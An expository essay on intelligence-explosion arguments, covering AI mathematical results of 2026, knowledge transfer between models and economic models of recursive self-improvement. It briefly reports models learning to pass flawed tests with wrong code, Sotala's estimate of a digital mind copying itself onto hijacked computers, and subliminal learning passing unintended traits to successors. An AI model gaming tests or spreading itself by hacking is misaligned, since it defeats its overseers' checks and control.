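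Because the reward doesn't depend on what a person would have written, a model can learn methods that no human has tried, much as AlphaGo Zero did when its only reward was for winning. But if the tests used to check its code let wrong code pass, training makes the model more likely to write wrong code.

It isn't surprising that AI made its first famous discoveries in mathematics, which has unusually good tools for checking proofs. In the programming language Lean, people or machines can write a proof so precisely that a program can verify every step. A proof that may have taken centuries to find can be checked by routine computation once it is written in Lean. Mathematicians also rarely have to wait for experiments, and much of what they have learned is available as text.

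### What AI discovered in mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing tools that apparently had not been applied to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician." Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. An expert may not want to spend a year trying to refute something all her colleagues believe, but a machine can try without taking much of anyone's time.

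The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was more fundamental. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which *n* switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches, and at least one of them must be in its named position. A proposed setting is easy to check, but finding one by trying every possibility can take up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for three hundred. The shortcuts people had found still took exponentially growing time in the worst case. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, states the hypothesis as the claim that this growth is unavoidable.

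Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) shows that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, an exponent of *n*/log₂*n*, which is not the paper's actual bound, would be about 102 for 1,024 switches, instead of 1,024. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. At Claude Opus 5.5's speed of 94 tokens a second, one copy would take about 41 hours to write that much. The result is also formalized in Lean.

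OpenAI's model had independently found a refutation. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, joined the group that checked the refutation. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release.

OpenAI's result does not make computers faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the better of its two algorithms tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The model acquired knowledge about what is possible in principle. That is a major discovery, but for it to speed up AI research, someone would still need to find an algorithm that helps with puzzles of ordinary size.

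The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. If true, it would tightly limit how unevenly prime numbers can be spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described a failed attempt to settle the hypothesis that still raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Even a share of 100 percent would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and any zeros off the line could be too sparse to affect the percentage.

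On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement experts had already vetted in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself, so people had to judge only the short statement.

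Hardly anyone understands the proof yet. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). That lack of understanding may be less of a handicap for a machine than for a mathematician, because a program can rely on a certified theorem whether or not any person can follow it.

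Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm on its own, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is the greater result, but it is weaker evidence of what a machine can discover alone. It does show how badly people had misjudged the pace of progress. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

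AI also makes mistakes where nobody has run such checks. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it had withdrawn three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is only 0.4 percent, but a day is little time to read 722 manuscripts. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI's announcement of the 3-SAT result, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to help make them understandable.

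### When only an experiment can check

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, and waiting for experiments slows a model's training as well as its research. A training program with 10,000 problems and 16 attempts at each needs 160,000 rewards. If each reward required a week-long cell experiment, and a laboratory could run a thousand at a time, collecting them all would take about three years.

Simulations can help where scientists already know the underlying rules well enough. Models can also learn from old experiments, but somebody has to have done those experiments first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded after training on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

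Scientists' reports suggest that they are now producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

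People aren't very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, so the seven-hour figure is uncertain. A longer backlog can help a lab. One that can run ten experiments a month does better with a hundred good ideas to choose from than with ten, provided it can tell which are the most promising. But choosing well takes knowledge that the lab may not have until it runs the experiments.

### How much a little evidence can tell

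The more machines can infer from old experiments, the fewer new ones they need. In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes an extreme view of how much can be inferred from little data. In the story, a human race much cleverer than ours receives a message from outside its universe, one frame at a time, with years between frames. People use those years to work out a surprising amount about the senders' world, and eventually outwit them. Yudkowsky also imagines an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam. He argues that by the third frame it would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

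Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took the opposite side the same year in his essay *Thinkism*. He complains that believers in a rapid singularity treat intelligence as if it could solve problems by thought alone. However clever a machine is, it can't cure a disease by reading what people have already written, because much of the necessary information isn't there and someone has to collect it from the world.

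Three frames of the falling apple give three heights. Some parabola passes through any three heights at three different times, so the frames can't even confirm that the apple accelerates steadily, as Newton's theory predicts. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, whereas a picture 4,000 pixels tall shows differences of about one part in 4,000. The frames may contain millions of bits, but practically none of them depend on whether Newton or Einstein is right.

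Yudkowsky can accept all this, since he claims only that Einstein's theory would be on the list. But his ideal reasoner gets its list by considering every theory that anyone could write down. There are about 10³⁰¹ candidates that take 1,000 bits to state, and no physical machine could go through them all. The ideal reasoner shows that a lack of evidence doesn't prevent anyone from *thinking of* the right theory, but we can learn little from it about how often a real machine would do so.

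Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for real machines. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Einstein finished the theory in November 1915.

By 1911, Einstein had most of the ingredients. He had realized that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and he had predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds a century. General relativity gives the extra turn in each orbit as

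6π*GM* / (*a*(1 − *e*²)*c*²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, *e* is how elongated the orbit is, and *c* is the speed of light. For Mercury, this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits a century make 43.

Einstein needed four more years of thought and help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, but no new experiment. This is about the best historical case for Yudkowsky's side. But the 43 arcseconds came from generations of astronomers using telescopes to observe one of the few places where Newton's theory visibly fails, and watching apples fall for a thousand years could not have replaced those observations.

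The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, as could a hint from an engineer who knows it. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers now use to train a leading model, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from, not because it couldn't have a new idea. Success would be much easier to interpret. The unit-distance result came from familiar tools, whereas a machine that arrived at curved spacetime by itself would have changed the concepts physicists thought in.

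Even then, general relativity is an unusually favorable case for pure thought. In April 1911, in Leiden, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance abruptly vanished. No theory of the time predicted this, and physicists didn't have a satisfactory explanation until 1957. A machine that had read everything published by April 1911 might have worked out why the planet Mercury's orbit drifts. Without equipment to cool the metal that far, the machine would have had little chance of guessing that its resistance vanishes.

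## Portability: moving knowledge between copies, systems and fields

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's discovery that cold mercury loses its electrical resistance was far easier to pass on than the skill needed to reproduce it. He could describe the result to other physicists in a few pages, but repeating the experiment required liquid helium, which no laboratory outside Leiden managed to make until 1923.

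An intelligence explosion depends on knowledge being portable. Knowledge can move between identical copies of an AI, between different AI systems, between machines and people, or from one field to another, but not every version of the explosion argument needs all of these. Copying is enough for a version in which a lab replaces hundreds of human researchers with thousands of AI ones. In Good's version, each machine designs a better successor rather than a copy of itself, so the successor has to get its predecessor's knowledge some other way or learn it again. An argument that starts with machines that excel at mathematics and programming, and ends with superintelligence, also needs knowledge to transfer from those fields to all the others.

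Moving knowledge from machines to people matters to the loop only while people still do part of the work. But it also affects whether the result would be a singularity, in the sense of change that outruns human understanding.

### Copies that learn together

Geoffrey Hinton thinks copying gives machines an enormous advantage. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) contrasts digital computation with what he calls mortal computation. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made parts, but the same model can run on any of them, so it survives the loss of its hardware. An analog computer could use far less energy by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, but what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them, much as a person's knowledge is lost when the brain dies. A younger analog machine could learn to imitate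 the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process."

Digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their individual changes to the weights. Geoffrey Hinton says in a podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits for a sentence, so one exchange would equal ten billion sentences. At twenty words each, a person would need about 2,500 years to say them all without a break. The abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* makes a more modest claim, that sharing weights makes these models "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information.

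Developers already use this method to train large models. Suppose three copies start with identical weights, and one of those weights is 5.0. Each copy reads different text and calculates how to change the weight to predict that text better. The first copy gets a rise of 0.3, the second a fall of 0.1 and the third a rise of 0.4. The average is a rise of 0.2, so all three copies set the weight to 5.2. They do the same for every other weight, so they are identical again before they read more text.

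For the simplest training algorithm, this gives exactly the same result as one model reading all the text at once. If *Lᵢ*(*w*) is the error of copy *i* on its own text, and ∇ stands for the direction in which the error rises fastest, then with *N* copies

(1/*N*) Σ ∇*Lᵢ*(*w*) = ∇[(1/*N*) Σ *Lᵢ*(*w*)].

The left side is the average of the separate calculations, and the right side is one calculation on the average error. They are equal because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, but only if every copy uses the same weights *w*.

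Hinton's trillion bits are the size of the message, which contains far less new knowledge than that. If a copy reads a million tokens, or 750,000 words, the text holds only about four million bits of information, at one bit per letter. Another copy could work out the same change to the weights from the text alone. When copies average their weight changes, they mainly save work, since a thousand copies can each do a thousandth of the reading and all benefit. That is still a big advantage over people, because a thousand students who each read one book can't pool what they learned without a lot of talking.

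Also, this kind of sharing takes place during training. Deployed agents that work together mostly exchange text, as people do. A developer can start several copies from the same context window, and each starts with all the information in it. But two agents that have since done different work can't average their context windows, so one has to read the other's notes.

### Copying whole minds and single skills

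Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives an earlier and broader account of these advantages. A person needs two or three decades to become capable of productive work, and raising a child in the US cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over eighteen years at the time. Copying a digital mind takes very little time and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run the copy.

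Sotala also estimated how many copies one mind could make by hacking. The largest estimate for the size of a network of hijacked computers was 350,000 machines. If each had a hundred times the power of a 2012 personal computer, and a mind needed 10¹³ operations a second, the network could run about 12,000 copies. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used nearly as many agents without hacking. Running a population of this size is therefore no longer speculative, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because nobody knows how much computation a human-level mind requires.

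Sotala expected copies to understand each other better than people do, because misunderstandings arise when the same word means different things to different minds. He also suggested that digital minds could package a skill as a module, so that once one mind mastered it, all the others could have it. He cautioned that both advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify.

Neural networks have turned out to be hard to understand but fairly easy to modify. The nearest thing to Sotala's module is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula

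*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *W*₀ is a table of the model's original weights, *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product is the change, *r* is their width, and *α* controls the size of the change. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* with *r* = 8 hold only 65,536 between them. Anyone with the same base model can add that small file and get the skill. The adapter is useless to a model of a different shape, and two adapters can interfere with each other, so this is a more limited kind of portability than Sotala had in mind.

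### Why it is hard to merge what copies learn separately

If two copies of a model spend a month learning in different hospitals, their weights diverge. Averaging their changes is then no longer guaranteed to be exact, because each copy calculated its later changes from different weights.

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. For example, a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, might give right answers whenever *a* × *b* = 4. If one copy has settled on *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and the other on *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, both give right answers. But averaging their weights gives *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 2.5, whose product is 6.25. In a real network, millions of weights depend on each other in this way.

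Averaging can also dilute a skill that only one copy has. If learning cardiology raised one weight from 0 to 1 in the first copy, and learning dermatology raised a different weight from 0 to 1 in the second, averaging the copies leaves both weights at 0.5. Adding the two changes to the original model would keep both weights at 1. This works as long as the skills use different weights, but if learning cardiology raises a weight that learning dermatology lowers, the changes cancel.

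A little drift between copies does little harm. Some training methods let copies take hundreds of steps independently before averaging their weights, and developers have merged separately trained versions of one model with good results. When copies have drifted too far, the lab can train one model on their combined records. This preserves more but is much slower than exchanging weights, so copying a model is easier than merging two copies that have had different experiences.

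### From one model to a different one

Averaging weights doesn't work between models of different shapes, because there is no way to pair the weights up. Knowledge can still pass from one to the other by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Hinton's analog machines would have to share knowledge this way, though digital models can do it much faster.

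Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compare two forms of it. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher has written. With soft labels, it trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher expects "river" with 60 percent probability, "lake" with 30 and "sea" with 10. Its written text contains only one of these words, whereas the probabilities also show that "lake" was a reasonable alternative. One common measure of how far the student is from the teacher is

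Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the student gives the three words 40, 40 and 20 percent, the gap is about 0.13 bits. It reaches zero only when all three probabilities match.

Training on soft labels requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models must split text into tokens in compatible ways. Hard labels require only the text, so a rival company can use them if it can ask the teacher enough questions. Neither form transfers knowledge that never appears in the teacher's answers. Imitation alone also can't reliably put the student ahead of the teacher. In Good's argument, distillation could therefore bring a successor up to its predecessor's level with fairly few resources, but the successor would still need a better design or further learning to surpass it.

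Distillation can also transfer things that nobody intended. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on the remaining numbers, without telling it about cats.
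4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. If the teacher and student start out identical, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, which can also transfer the preference.

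Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training and 50.4 percent afterward, but in only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt it had seen during training.

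Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it helps a great deal with number sequences. They counted the runs in which a student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student came from the same small model, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points.

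In one family of models, part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues made up new sequences that matched only those frequencies, the sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer. Soft labels worked more consistently across models, passing a preference for bears between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. With soft labels, the student could learn from the probability the teacher gave to "bear" even where the text didn't mention one.

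These experiments are weak evidence that *useful* knowledge moves this easily, because a liking for bears is very simple and nobody has taught a model chemistry through lists of numbers. They are better evidence that a developer can't choose exactly what a successor inherits. In the tests with soft labels, a model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger model in its family, up to 2.8 billion weights, so a more capable successor might still inherit its predecessor's quirks.

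### What people know and can't write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist avoids falling by steering toward the side they are falling to. For a given lean, the curve they follow is a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner. Philosophers call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. Laboratories depend on it too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied groups trying to build a new kind of laser, and found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. The successful groups had spent time with people who had already built one.

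Machine learning gets around part of this problem. Nobody can write down full instructions for recognizing a face, but a network can learn to do it from examples. The network's skill is tacit in Polanyi's sense, since training doesn't produce a written rule either, but a developer can copy it exactly by copying the weights. A master glassblower has to train each apprentice for years, but if a robot ever learned to blow glass as well as the master, its skill could be copied to every identical robot by the end of the day.

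However, the examples have to exist first. Text and video capture only part of what a skilled technician does, and they may not capture how the technician can tell that a pump sounds wrong. A machine that takes over the work will have to learn much of this by doing the work.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described another kind of knowledge that is hard to collect. In a 1945 essay on how societies use knowledge, he pointed out that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Unlike the cyclist's skill, this knowledge can usually be put into words, but it is spread among millions of people, it soon goes out of date, and those who have it may not want to share it. Books would not contain it, so a machine could not get it by reading them. Copies working in thousands of firms could each learn the local facts,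 but their owners would often forbid them to pool what they found.

Hayek's point matters more for an AI that has to run an economy or build factories than for one that improves software in a single lab. In the lab, most of the local knowledge is about code, experiments and computers that the lab already controls, and agents can record much of it as they work.

When knowledge moves from machines to people, the main limit is how fast people can learn, as it was for the machine Good imagined. At two minutes a page, which is very quick for mathematics, reading the 250,000 pages of this year's Riemann proof would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A machine can write a shorter explanation, but even a good one takes time to absorb. If people have to understand each advance before the next begins, they will slow the loop to roughly their own pace. If they only check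 that the results work, the loop can run much faster, but they will understand less and less about why anything works.

### From mathematics to other fields

Being a chess champion doesn't make someone a good doctor, and a machine that proves theorems may not be good at medicine either. Researchers test whether skills transfer between fields by training language models in one field and measuring how their performance changes in others.

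Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than twenty models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained one model with 14 billion weights on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised its score on a coding test from 29.7 to 40.6 percent and left instruction-following about the same, at 70 percent. Distillation, which trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, lowered the coding score to 21.9 percent and instruction-following from 69 to 42 percent. Distillation can therefore transfer a skill between systems while damaging other skills.

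In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The table shows the change in its scores, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
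| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that almost any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why mathematics, code and science benefit from each other while abstract logic gains little. On this view, much of what looks like transfer between fields is a model getting better at using what it already knew.

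Some of the gains may be smaller than they look. The science test gives four choices for each question, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model started at around 10 percent, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and after training on mathematics it still scored only 19.6 percent. This is little evidence that it learned any science from the mathematics. Huan and colleagues' results are more convincing because their model rose from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on a harder set of the same kind of question.

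Even the direction of the effect can vary between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their account, training makes the strategies that worked in mathematics more common on all tasks, including those where they don't work.

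Suppose a model uses algebra on half its problems and tries every case on the other half. In one new field, algebra succeeds 80 percent of the time and trying every case 20 percent, so the model gets 50 percent right. If training on mathematics makes it choose algebra 90 percent of the time, without changing how well it carries out either strategy, its score rises to 74 percent. In another field, where the success rates are reversed, the same training lowers its score from 50 to 26 percent.

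Cheng and colleagues found that after training, Qwen used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. The trained models usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. This could matter a lot for discovery, because a researcher who can check answers automatically can tolerate a thousand failures, but loses out if the model no longer tries the unusual approach that would have worked. There were exceptions. On one planning task that Qwen had rarely solved before training, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent.

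All these experiments used fairly small models and brief training, so they are a poor guide to exactly how much the leading models transfer. Developers of those models also don't have to rely on transfer, because they can train on many fields together. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of mathematics, science and logic, it scored 80 percent in mathematics, 40 percent in science and 95 percent in logic. Models trained on each field alone scored 83, 38 and 88 percent, so mixing the fields lowered only the mathematics score, by 3 points.

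The early part of an intelligence explosion doesn't need much transfer, since AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments that run on computers. Getting from there to superintelligence in almost every field is harder. Developers can train models directly in any field where they can check the answers, so transfer matters most in fields like diplomacy, where nobody can write a program to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The experiments with mathematics and logic give little reason to assume that ability will carry over to such fields.

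### Would one project pull ahead?

If AI projects can easily use each other's knowledge, many of them should advance together. If they can't, the leader may leave the rest far behind. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI very rapidly improving itself.)

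Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found tools that help improve each other. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were many years ahead in a very powerful technology and were using their tools to improve their tools. But they didn't take over anything, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

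According to Hanson, a leader's advantage over competitors grows if early wins bring more resources, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, and if competitors share standards that let them use what leaks. He thinks farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive, but the people who designed the next tools still had the same brains. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

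Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI projects could trade what their systems had learned. Hanson expected much of an AI's power to come from a large stock of knowledge, which projects could share or sell. Yudkowsky put more weight on the design of the mind, and thought AIs with different designs would find it very hard to use each other's knowledge.

Since then, Hanson's view of how much knowledge and accumulated detail matter has held up better. The leading models learn from trillions of tokens, and no small team has built one from a few brilliant insights. Yudkowsky was right that differently built systems can't simply exchange their internals, as the problem of merging weights shows. But this has been less of a barrier than he expected, because the systems all read and write the same languages. Projects can learn most of their knowledge from the same public text instead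 of trading it, and distillation lets a trailing project train its model on a leading model's answers even if the designs differ. The labs' designs have also converged, so a published idea that improves one large language model will often improve another.

The leading projects seem close together in some areas. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that neither lab is far ahead in mathematics. This is only one result, however, and the companies may be much further apart in other areas.

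None of this answers Yudkowsky's point about recursivity, because a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the leader's capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 percent of it. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months, a follower six months behind has only an eighth. The follower's own AI would speed up its research too, and might shorten the delay. But the follower can learn from the answers of the leader's model only if it can ask that model questions, and the leader can prevent this by using its best model only inside the company, as UberTool planned to do with its tools.

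## Self-improvement: whether research pays back enough to sustain itself

A lab that keeps its best model to itself pulls further ahead only if the model's work speeds up the lab's next improvements. The intelligence explosion depends on this self-improvement assumption.

Many systems improve themselves without getting better at improving. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster. Programmers can run it on its own code to make it faster too, but a second run achieves nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one. AlphaZero kept improving at Go, but its skill never changed how it learned. To get better at improving, a system has to put its gains into the work that produces the next gain. An AI that halves the cost of running AI researchers does this, since the lab can then afford twice as many.

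Even that may not be enough. If the next halving of the cost takes three times as much research as the last, twice as many researchers will still take longer to achieve it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Contrary to Good, they point out that full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee this.

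Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the returns are the additional thinking those minds make possible. Part of his evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Natural selection produced brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's in a few million years, and they would probably have stopped growing earlier if returns had diminished steeply. This is a fair reason to think that minds somewhat better than an ape's weren't especially hard for evolution to produce. But it is weak evidence about whether self-improvement can sustain itself, because hominids didn't use their intelligence to design better brains. Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem and called for models that could be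 checked against history.

### A model of research that supplies its own researchers

Economists who model this usually start from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones on technological growth. Applied to AI, its central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a lab gets out of each chip. *L* is research labor, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If it is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps slowing.

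AI changes this because better software can supply more researchers. If machines do all the research, then *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power that runs them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's. Doubling software efficiency would raise that to 40 million on the same chips.

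Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^*p*, where *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

If *p* is greater than 1, percentage growth rises as efficiency rises. That happens exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*. Since *β* is positive, this means the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

The ratio *r* measures returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When both grow at steady rates, the gain from adding researchers must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so efficiency grows *r* = *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. If *r* is 1.5, doubling research effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. When machines do the research, that gain is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

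A small difference in *p* matters a lot over time, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| | *p* = 1.2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less time | Same time | 15% more time |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
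| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Even at 0.8, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in twenty years, which would be a remarkable achievement but not an explosion.

The model describes a growing number of AI workers of the same quality, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls its result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion. The result is something of a lower bound, because a lab could also use its AI researchers to make AI smarter, and would do so whenever that was more effective.

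### Why falling research productivity doesn't settle it

The best-known evidence that progress takes more and more research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. It found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Crop yields and drug development show the same pattern. Across the US economy, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster.

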